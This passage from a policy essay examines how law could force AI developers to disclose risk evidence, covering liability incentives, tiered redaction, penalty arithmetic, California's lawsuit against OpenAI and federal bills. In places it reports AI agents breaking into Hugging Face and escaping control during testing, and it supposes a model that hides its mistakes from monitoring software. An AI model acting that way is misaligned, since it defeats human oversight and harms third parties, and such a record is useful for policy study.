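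An AI regulator could make the same offer when a new reporting law takes effect. Developers' files probably contain reportable events that nobody has recognised, since Anthropic's old test transcripts turned out to contain several break-ins. The regulator should make the offer only once, because a company that expects another amnesty will wait for it. For continuing disclosure, IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* summarises a proposal under which developers would pay a bond-like sum in advance and get it back in stages as long as they took part in good faith. The proposal would also shield companies from liability arising from what they report, and punish careless or deliberate misreporting.

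### Confidential reports in hospitals

American hospitals have more permanent protection. In 1999 the Institute of Medicine estimated that medical errors killed between 44,000 and 98,000 hospital patients a year in the United States, and argued that fear of lawsuits stopped staff from discussing them. The Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 lets a hospital send reports and analyses of errors to an outside patient safety organization, which studies them and advises its members. Lawyers for an injured patient generally can't obtain this material or use it in court. They can still obtain the patient's medical records, and a hospital can't make an existing document privileged by sending it to the organization.

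A federal inspector general reported in 2019 that 59% of general hospitals worked with such an organization, and that nearly all of those found it valuable. These figures do not show that the arrangement has saved lives. The national database meant to combine the reports opened only in 2019, 14 years after the law passed.

The drawback of the privilege is that a family may never learn why a patient died, even if the hospital's own analysis identified the cause. Hospitals have also tried to extend the privilege. In 2017 the Florida Supreme Court rejected an attempt to apply it to incident reports that state law already required hospitals to keep.

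Ezell and Bucknall include wider legal privileges among their options for AI. Such a privilege could have limits like those in the hospital law. A developer could keep its staff's candid explanation of a failure out of court, but anyone who sued could still obtain the logs, test scores and times of alarms. US air accident law makes a similar distinction. Crash victims can't use the National Transportation Safety Board's conclusions in a damages case, but they can use the facts its investigators collected. An AI privilege should also apply only if the developer sends the regulator the same analysis, so that the public gets something in return for the secrecy.

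### Whether to write down a worrying result

Suppose an engineer notices that a new model sometimes hides its mistakes from the software that monitors it. The law gives the company some reason to prefer that the engineer mention this in conversation rather than record it, because a written warning is the best evidence that the company knew of the danger. Most US claims over a dangerous product or careless conduct depend at least partly on what the company knew or should have known, and a jury can add punitive damages if the company knew of a danger and ignored it.

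An invented example illustrates the incentive. The engineer's model has a 2% chance of causing serious harm, and a $2 million fix would cut that chance to 0.5%. A court would award $500 million for the harm if a memo showed that the developer had ignored a warning, and $100 million if there were no evidence of this.

| What the developer does | Expected cost today | Expected cost if courts presume the worst about missing records |
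|---|---|---|
| Records the problem and fixes it | $2.5 million | $2.5 million |
| Records it and does nothing | $10 million | $10 million |
| Keeps no record and does nothing | $2 million | $10 million |

Under the first rule, a developer does best to write nothing down. If a court instead treated the missing record as proof that the developer had ignored a warning, recording the problem and fixing it would be the best choice.

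Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, are more optimistic about the present rules, arguing that thorough records reduce a company's legal exposure. They cite research on nuclear security in which judges, lawyers and insurers said that good documentation could do so. This is probably right for a developer that acts on what it finds, since its records show that it took care, but it offers little reassurance to a developer that finds a problem and releases the model anyway.

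Ignorance is not a complete defence either. Kierans and colleagues cite a 1932 case in which a court held a tugboat's owner responsible for lost cargo because the boat had no working radio receiver, although most tugs had none. A radio was cheap compared with the cargo. By the same reasoning, an AI developer that skipped an inexpensive safety test could be negligent even if all its competitors skipped it too. But the victim would have to convince the court that the test was reasonable and would have revealed the danger, which is hard when nobody ran it.

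American courts can already presume that destroyed evidence was unfavourable to the company that destroyed it, but only in narrow circumstances. A company must preserve relevant records once it can reasonably expect a lawsuit. If it then loses electronic files through carelessness, a federal court can order steps to repair the damage, but it may tell the jury to assume that the files were unfavourable only if the company meant to keep them from the other side. A developer will usually escape the presumption if it routinely deletes its agents' logs after 30 days, before anyone has complained, or if it never created the logs.

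From 9 December 2026, EU countries must apply new product liability rules that cover software, including AI. If a company doesn't disclose evidence when a court orders it to, the court must presume that the product was defective unless the company proves otherwise. The company also can't escape liability by saying that it didn't know of the defect, because the test is whether anyone could have discovered it with the scientific knowledge of the time. These rules mainly help individuals who have suffered injury or lost property or data. A separate proposal on AI liability would have let courts presume that a company had breached its duty of care if it withheld evidence, but the European Commission abandoned that proposal in 2025.

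A presumption against companies with missing records works best when the law lists the records they must keep, since otherwise lawyers could treat any gap as suspicious. The US Toxic Substances Control Act, for example, requires companies to record allegations that a chemical caused significant harm, even without proof, and to keep those about employees' health for 30 years and others for five. Staff who can grasp the significance of a substantial risk are personally responsible for reporting it, but *A Practitioner's Guide to the Toxic Substances Control Act* explains that they meet this duty by reporting it through the company's internal procedure. Under a similar rule for AI, an engineer would be safer writing a memo about a risk than keeping quiet, and a manager who discouraged the memo would be asking the engineer to break the law.

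Another approach is strict liability, which would make developers pay for harm whether or not they knew of the risk. A memo would then no longer decide whether victims receive compensation. US nuclear law comes close to this for major accidents, in which plant operators give up most of their legal defences. In return, the law caps what the industry has to pay. Kierans and colleagues note that the cap limits compensation but not the damage a disaster could do. A cap for AI would also weaken developers' reason to prevent the worst outcomes, so it would need to come with required tests and inspections.

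### Details too dangerous to publish

Some risk evidence should stay secret. A full report on a biology test might contain the model's correct instructions for growing a virus, and a report on a hacking test might describe a flaw that nobody has fixed.

Biologists faced this problem in 2011, when two research teams made the H5N1 bird flu virus spread between ferrets through the air. A US advisory board recommended publishing the conclusions without the methods, which the government would share with scientists who needed them. But officials had no workable system for choosing those scientists and sending them the details. In March 2012 the board reversed its advice after seeing revised papers, and journals published both in full. Governments need to set up restricted access in advance, or officials will have to either publish everything or withhold it all.

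The usual proposal for AI is tiered disclosure, in which different readers see different amounts of information. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) call for it in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, which followed a workshop with 22 experts. They also describe how secrecy makes risk estimates harder to check. People who estimate the chance of an AI disaster have almost no past cases to compare their estimates against, partly because near misses are poorly documented.

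Under tiered disclosure, a developer whose model had failed a biological-risk test might report it like this:

| Reader | What the reader sees |
|---|---|
| Public | The model scored 47% where 40% was the danger mark; the number of attempts; the safeguards added; a note that one section on laboratory methods is missing |
| Regulator | The full report, with every score, the test design, staff disagreements and the reason for each redaction |
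| Approved outside experts | The questions and the model's answers, on secure computers they can't copy from |

The regulator's copy of the evidence would be worth stealing, so the most dangerous passages could stay on the developer's computers, where officials and approved experts could read them at any time. The regulator should hold a digital fingerprint of those files so that it could detect any changes by the developer.

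Developers may be tempted to cite security as an excuse for withholding evidence because outsiders can't easily challenge it. A developer could refuse to describe its monitoring on the ground that criminals would exploit the gaps, when it really wanted to avoid embarrassment. The Frontier Model Forum wants governments to define precisely what companies have to share, and companies should have to describe what they withhold with the same precision.

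The simplest safeguard is a list of facts that a developer can never redact, such as the existence and date of a test, whether the model passed, how many times the developer ran the test and whether it released the model anyway. None of these facts would help anyone build a weapon. The developer would have to justify every other redaction separately, and a named executive would sign each justification. Redactions about software flaws could expire 90 days after the developer tells whoever can fix them, a deadline already common among security researchers. Redactions about biological methods might need to last for decades.

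Someone independent also has to read what the developer redacted. A small office could check a random sample of redactions, much like the re-checks of audits. If it found an unjustified redaction, the regulator could examine the developer's other redactions at the developer's expense and publish anything wrongly withheld.

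## Enforcement, penalties and constitutional limits

Disclosure rules require developers to hand over information that may delay a launch, drive away customers or help someone sue. Some developers will obey out of conviction, or because their staff would object to concealment. A developer that considers only profit will obey if it expects to lose more from concealment than it gains.

### When concealment pays

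The economist Gary Becker set out the arithmetic of deterrence in 1968. Applied to disclosure, a penalty deters concealment if:

p × (F + L) > G

Here p is the chance that the company gets caught, F is the penalty, L is the company's other losses when the truth comes out, such as lost customers and damages, and G is what it gains by concealing.

Suppose a developer's new model fails a biological-risk test shortly before launch. Fixing the model would cost $50 million in delayed sales, and the developer estimates a 20% chance that anyone would find out if it hid the result. If the developer has nothing else to lose, the penalty must exceed $250 million to deter concealment, because 20% of $250 million is $50 million. California's SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million per violation. The expected penalty for one violation is therefore $200,000, or 0.4% of what the developer saves by hiding the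 result, and a developer certain to be caught would still come out $49 million ahead.

The total penalty depends largely on how a court counts violations. At the maximum penalty per violation, California would have to prove 250 violations to reach $250 million. A court might treat a false safety report as a single violation, or it might count each day the report stayed online, in which case 250 days would be enough. SB 53 does not say that each day counts separately.

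A smaller fine can deter concealment if the developer would also suffer other losses when caught. If discovery would cost it $200 million in lost business and damages, a fine of just over $50 million would be enough. But these losses are smallest when the danger falls on people other than the developer's customers.

Better detection also reduces the fine needed. If the chance of getting caught rises from 20% to 80%, the necessary penalty falls from $250 million to $62.5 million. Whistleblower protection, outside evaluators and compulsory records can therefore make a smaller fine sufficient, though a $1 million cap would still be too low. Detection also depends on how safe insiders feel. In *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*, Duball relays a report that OpenAI fired three safety employees for allegedly sharing confidential information with independent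 evaluators. OpenAI said they had mishandled sensitive information. Whichever account is right, the employees' former colleagues may now be more careful about what they tell an evaluator.

Even a large fine does little to deter companies if officials don't impose it. If they pursue only half the violations they find, the chance of a penalty in the example falls to 10%, and the fine has to exceed $500 million. American drug regulators could have fined sponsors billions of dollars for unreported trial results but, as far as researchers could tell, collected nothing.

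DuPont's penalty for not reporting what it knew about PFOA was much smaller than the later settlement of injury claims. In 2005 DuPont agreed to pay $16.5 million, which the journalist Nathaniel Rich later reported was less than 2% of its profit from PFOA that year. In 2017 DuPont and Chemours, a company it had spun off, agreed to pay about $671 million, some 40 times the penalty, to settle roughly 3,550 injury claims.

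That $671 million payment came in 2017, 33 years after DuPont found the chemical in local tap water. A manager in 1984 who could earn 7% a year on the company's money would have needed to invest only about $72 million to cover it, even if the company had been certain to pay. Few managers expect to be in the same job three decades later, which weakens the deterrent further.

Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine a provider of general-purpose AI models up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with revenue of $20 billion, the maximum is $600 million. At a 20% chance of detection, the expected cost of that fine is $120 million, more than twice the gain in the example. A developer with revenue below about $8.3 billion, whose maximum fine would be under $250 million, could still gain more than it expects to lose. The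 Commission also need not impose the maximum on anyone.

Shareholders bear the cost of a company's fine, while the managers who hid the evidence may keep their bonuses. US law addresses this problem in financial reporting by making chief executives personally certify their companies' accounts. Those who wilfully certify a false report face up to a $5 million fine and 20 years in prison. Requiring executives to certify safety reports would give them a strong reason to ask what staff had left out. It might also lead them to approve only vague reports, so the law would have to specify the facts they certify.

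The law should penalize developers for hiding a bad result, not for getting one, because a developer that expects a fine for failing a test has a reason not to run it. For the same reason, the penalty for skipping a required test should be at least as large as the penalty for concealing its result.

### Who can demand the files

Cal OES, the California emergency office, has the weakest powers, because SB 53 does not expressly let it demand anything beyond the reports developers send. It is also responsible for handling earthquakes and wildfires. Only the state's attorney general can sue for penalties under the act.

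The attorney general can issue subpoenas, legal orders to produce documents or testimony, before filing any lawsuit. If a company resists, the office has to ask a judge to enforce the order, which takes time. Its staff also need to understand what they receive. *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps*, by the lawyers Hirst and Hossain, reports that the office planned to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists". The complaint the office later filed against OpenAI lists eight lawyers besides the attorney general, Rob Bonta. Like METR's investigators, these lawyers would probably need an AI model to get through the transcripts of OpenAI's agents.

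The Commission's AI Office has the strongest formal powers. It can require a provider to supply documents. The Commission can fine a provider for giving misleading answers or refusing access to a model, and can order a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The office had more than 125 staff in 2025, but many worked on research funding and help for European companies rather than on the safety of frontier models. Its powers mainly cover models on the European market, so a developer may contest a demand for files about a prototype it never sold.

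The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, has broad investigative powers that predate AI. It can demand documents from a company it suspects of deceiving consumers, and it can order whole industries to file special reports even when it suspects no wrongdoing. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies, including OpenAI and Meta, to explain how they tested companion chatbots for harm to children. A year later, Duball noted reports that an FTC investigation of OpenAI and other developers was likely to escalate.

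The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deceptive statement, but it can fine one that breaks an earlier order. Facebook paid $5 billion in 2019 for breaching a 2012 privacy order. Similarly, an AI developer that misrepresented its tests could agree to an order requiring honest reports, then risk a large fine if it lied again. The FTC is therefore more useful against repeated concealment than against a first offense. A president who opposes AI regulation can also steer the agency's priorities elsewhere.

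### California's case against OpenAI

Bonta's office began investigating OpenAI in September 2026, after the company's agents broke into Hugging Face. It served a subpoena on 30 September and announced it the next day. On 16 November, 47 days after the subpoena, it sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court.

The suit relies on two general laws, the only ones cited as grounds on the complaint's first page. California's Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and the state says that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards. Public nuisance law covers conduct that interferes with rights shared by a community, and the state says that OpenAI's experiments endangered anyone with a computer connected to the internet. Neither claim requires a catastrophe on SB 53's scale, which may explain why the state led with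 them.

According to the California Attorney General, OpenAI told the office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The company had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, according to the summary of the complaint in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). If the two figures count the same kind of event, which they may not, the public had heard of about a third of them. By 30 September, OpenAI had also sent notices to 100 outside organisations possibly affected by its models' activity, so some of those organisations knew about incidents that the public did not.

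This is fairly strong evidence that compulsory questions reveal more than voluntary disclosure, since the higher figure came out only after the state began to investigate. The complaint says that OpenAI otherwise answered the subpoenas with only public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. These remain one side's allegations.

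Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, quotes OpenAI's reply that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. A spokesman pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published and said it would keep working with the attorney general. OpenAI has published more about this incident than most companies would, but that doesn't answer the state's complaint about the incidents it has not described.

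The financial risk also depends on how a court counts violations. The state asks for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation of the Unfair Competition Law. If a court counted 80 incidents as violations by each of two defendants, the total would be $400,000. But courts can also count each misleading communication to the public as a violation. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for deceptive marketing of surgical mesh. The total was so high because the company had distributed so many brochures and other materials. A safety promise on a popular website could reach more people than those brochures did, though the state would have to show that it was misleading.

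The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations and to change how it tests models. In an earlier nuisance case, three companies agreed in 2019 to pay $305 million after California cities and counties sued them over lead paint in homes. The local governments had to show that the companies knew of the hazard when they promoted the paint, and did so with historical records. Internal records could matter just as much in the case against OpenAI.

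*Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, from the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office, reports that a group of 15 states also sought answers about the break-in. A joint demand lets states with few technical staff share the work, and makes it harder for a company to give each state a different account.

### Three federal bills

In early December 2026, Congress had three serious proposals for frontier AI, none of which had become law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. All three would set up a new regulator in the Commerce Department, create a system for evaluating advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones.

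Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act revises a bill that she and Republican Jay Obernolte introduced in July. Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to a press release carried by Targeted News Service. The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft by Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer. Maloy is the only Republican formally backing any of the three.

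| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | July version: model reports, safety frameworks and incident reports | Developers must satisfy a regulator before release | Safety frameworks, incident reports and greater transparency |
| Evaluators | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government staff inside the companies |
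| Power to block a model | Yes | Yes, because release requires approval | Yes, including emergency orders |
| Main sanctions | Blocking orders; July version: up to $10 million per violation per day | Refusal of approval | Civil penalties, blocking orders and liability to third parties |
| Stronger state laws | Remain in force | Remain in force | Remain in force |

The bills differ most in what happens to a developer that stays silent. Under the MONITOR Act's licensing system, a developer that tells the regulator nothing can't release its model. The regulator doesn't have to prove the developer is hiding something, so the chance of detection matters much less than it does with a fine. But requiring a licence for release gives a developer little reason to disclose problems in a model it keeps for its own use.

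The SAFE AI Act draft covers that case. Government evaluators would test models before a company used them internally as well as before release. The draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. Under such a rule, Hugging Face could have sought compensation from OpenAI without showing that OpenAI had broken a promise. Both changes would discourage concealment, the first by making detection more likely and the second by increasing what a company loses.

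The FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards, so it relies most heavily on disclosure and outside review. The fines in its July version would have been far more effective than California's. At $10 million a day, they would have reached the $250 million needed in the example after 25 days of concealment. But that version gave the Commerce Department little power to investigate, so the fines would have been hard to use against a developer that kept quiet.

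Rep. Sara Jacobs calls the SAFE proposal "a floor – not a ceiling", meaning that states could go further (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The proposal's main weakness is delay. The Commerce Secretary would get emergency powers almost immediately, but Hashim and colleagues note that most other measures would take 18 months to start. If the president signed the bill in January 2027, developers would not face most of its duties until July 2028, and they will probably have replaced their current models several times by then.

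Until Congress acts, federal policy depends largely on developers' promises. In the autumn of 2026 OpenAI and other developers accepted a White House framework that includes stronger internal oversight and independent audits. The administration then gave frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside auditors. The framework is not binding, so a developer that breaks it risks displeasing the president but faces no legal penalty for the breach itself. It could still face a claim for deceiving the public if it had advertised its compliance.

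### One federal rule or many state laws

Six months earlier, the main proposals in Congress would have preempted state laws, meaning that federal law would have displaced them. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a June draft by Obernolte and Trahan that would have done this for three years. Their July bill had a narrower preemption clause, covering transparency, audits and incident reporting. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), the sponsors wanted uniform standards rather than a patchwork of state regulations.

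The case for a single national rule is reasonable. An AI agent that escapes from a server in California can attack a company in New York within seconds, so it makes little sense for the reporting deadline to be 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. Federal officials can compare a model's answers with classified knowledge about weapons, which a state emergency office can't do. A national regulator could also hire a team of specialists, whereas 50 states would compete for the same few people. Voters in Ohio have no say over a California law that in practice sets the rules for every large developer.

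The state laws are fairly consistent so far, however. California, New York and Illinois use the same computing and revenue thresholds and nearly the same definition of a reportable incident. A developer could comply with most of their rules by writing one framework and meeting the shortest deadline. SB 53 also provides for Cal OES to accept reports made under an equivalent federal law. Companies would have a stronger complaint if states began to require conflicting tests.

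States can also act when the federal government does not. They won the 1998 settlement that made the tobacco companies' files public, and California learned of OpenAI's 80 incidents while Congress was still drafting bills. The industry could more easily influence a single federal regulator, and a new president could stop that regulator from enforcing the law. If several states can also demand documents, a company has to persuade all of them not to.

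Cigarette law shows how a federal override of state rules can also block lawsuits. Tobacco companies accepted a mild federal warning label in the 1960s, and Congress barred states from adding their own. In 1992 the Supreme Court ruled that a later version of the law also blocked smokers from suing over the lack of stronger warnings in cigarette advertising after 1969. The Court still allowed fraud claims, without which the companies would have escaped many of the legal consequences that followed. A federal AI law that displaced state reporting rules could preserve claims for fraud and personal injury.

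A court might also strike down the federal disclosure duties on free-speech grounds but leave the override of state laws in force. Developers would then have no duty to disclose under federal or state law. Congress could prevent this by providing that the override ends if the federal duties do.

California has used the same power against its own local governments. SB 53 bans new city and county rules about how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. A developer that had to report separately to San Francisco, Oakland and Los Angeles would object for much the same reason as one that had to report to 50 states. The ban also means that if California enforces its law weakly, its cities can't respond with new rules of their own.

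For now the conflict is mainly between the states and the White House. In December 2025 President Trump issued an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order can't repeal a state statute, so the task force would have to persuade a judge that the statute violates the Constitution or conflicts with a federal law. By December 2026 all three federal bills preserved stronger state laws, which Hashim and colleagues call a remarkable political shift. Congress could still remove that protection in the final negotiations over any of the bills.

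### Free speech and compelled disclosure

The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects people and companies from being forced to speak as well as from censorship. Courts usually apply their strictest test when a law dictates the content of speech. The government must then show that the law serves a compelling interest and restricts speech no more than necessary, and few laws pass this test.

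Product labels and price notices would be impossible under that test, so courts apply a more lenient one to some commercial disclosures. It comes from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985). A lawyer had advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, without mentioning that they might still owe court costs. The Supreme Court held that Ohio could require him to disclose those possible costs. Under this test, a state may require disclosure of "purely factual and uncontroversial information" about a product or service if the requirement is reasonably related to a legitimate aim, such as preventing deception, and is not unduly burdensome.

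A report on a dangerous AI model might not qualify for this lenient test, because people disagree about the danger. In 2023 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, blocked a state rule requiring a cancer warning on products containing the weedkiller glyphosate. A World Health Organization agency had classified glyphosate as a probable carcinogen, but the EPA and other regulators disagreed, so the court decided that the warning did not meet the test's requirement to be uncontroversial. A court would probably also block a compulsory notice that a chatbot "may cause a catastrophe".

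*X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024) is a closer precedent. A California law required large social media companies to report to the attorney general on how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech, extremism and disinformation. The state would then publish the reports. X, formerly Twitter, sued, and the Ninth Circuit held that these requirements probably violated the First Amendment because they made a company state its opinions on contested political subjects instead of describing the terms of a sale. In February 2025 California agreed not to enforce the requirements.

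Some transparency laws may still survive after this ruling. A developer's account of how a model scored on a virology test is much more factual than a definition of extremism. SB 53 also lets developers write their own frameworks and doesn't tell them what to conclude. But "catastrophic risk" is the state's category, and a developer that thinks such risks are fanciful could object to having to publish an assessment of them.

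xAI is testing the limits of disclosure in a different case. A California law known as AB 2013, in force since January 2026, requires developers of publicly available generative AI to post a high-level summary of the data used to train it. As Simpson, in *xAI v. Bonta*, explains, xAI sued in late 2025, arguing that the law compels it to speak and destroys its trade secrets. A federal district court refused to suspend the law while the case continued, and xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit. The refusal was a setback for xAI, but it did not settle whether the law is constitutional. In April 2026 the company also sued to stop Colorado from enforcing its own AI law.

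xAI's trade-secret claim relies on the Fifth Amendment, under which the government must pay for property that it takes. PPC Land reports the company's argument that courts in other AI cases have let only the opposing lawyers see training data. Those orders help xAI to show that detailed training data deserve protection. They are weaker support for keeping back a high-level summary, which need not let a competitor copy anything.

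Tobacco companies used a similar argument to defeat a 1996 Massachusetts law that required them to list the ingredients of each brand, which the state could then publish. A federal appeals court struck the law down in 2002 as an uncompensated taking of trade secrets. But the Supreme Court had held in 1984 that a pesticide maker had no takings claim over safety data it gave the EPA knowing that the agency might disclose them. An AI law should therefore specify in advance which results the state will publish, and should require test scores instead of training methods.

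Duties to publish opinions are the most exposed to these challenges. They include duties to publish assessments of catastrophic risk, to explain what danger the developer considers acceptable, and to publish any warning written by the government. Duties to disclose facts, such as the date of a test, the number of attempts and the score, are safer. A system card is also easier to defend if it describes a product on sale, because it resembles an ordinary commercial disclosure. A public report on an unreleased model is harder to fit under the lenient test, since the developer isn't offering the model to anyone.

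Bans on lying are even safer from constitutional challenge, because the First Amendment doesn't protect fraud. The cigarette companies raised a free speech defense in the government's racketeering case and lost. Judge Kessler ordered them in 2006 to publish corrections about the dangers of smoking, but they argued over the wording for years, and the first advertisements didn't run until November 2017.

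Confidential reports to a regulator avoid some of these problems. The company doesn't have to publish a message, its trade secrets stay secret, and the duty is more like the accident and tax reports businesses have filed for decades. SB 53's summaries of risk from internal use take this form, which should make them easier to defend than a public report on the same models.

Rules that require companies to disclose information only to the government may still be unconstitutional. In the 2024 case *NetChoice v. Bonta*, the Ninth Circuit considered a California law that made online businesses assess whether their services could expose children to harmful content. Businesses had to give these assessments only to the attorney general, and only on request. The court still applied the strictest constitutional test and held that the requirement was probably unconstitutional. It objected that the law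 made companies judge, on the state's behalf, which content was harmful and then limit it.

A regulator can reduce this risk by asking for logs, test scores and existing internal documents instead of new opinions. An order to produce an engineer's memo doesn't require the company to endorse it. The public would see less of the evidence directly, so the regulator would need permission to publish its own findings. Those findings would be the government's speech, and the developer could still dispute them.
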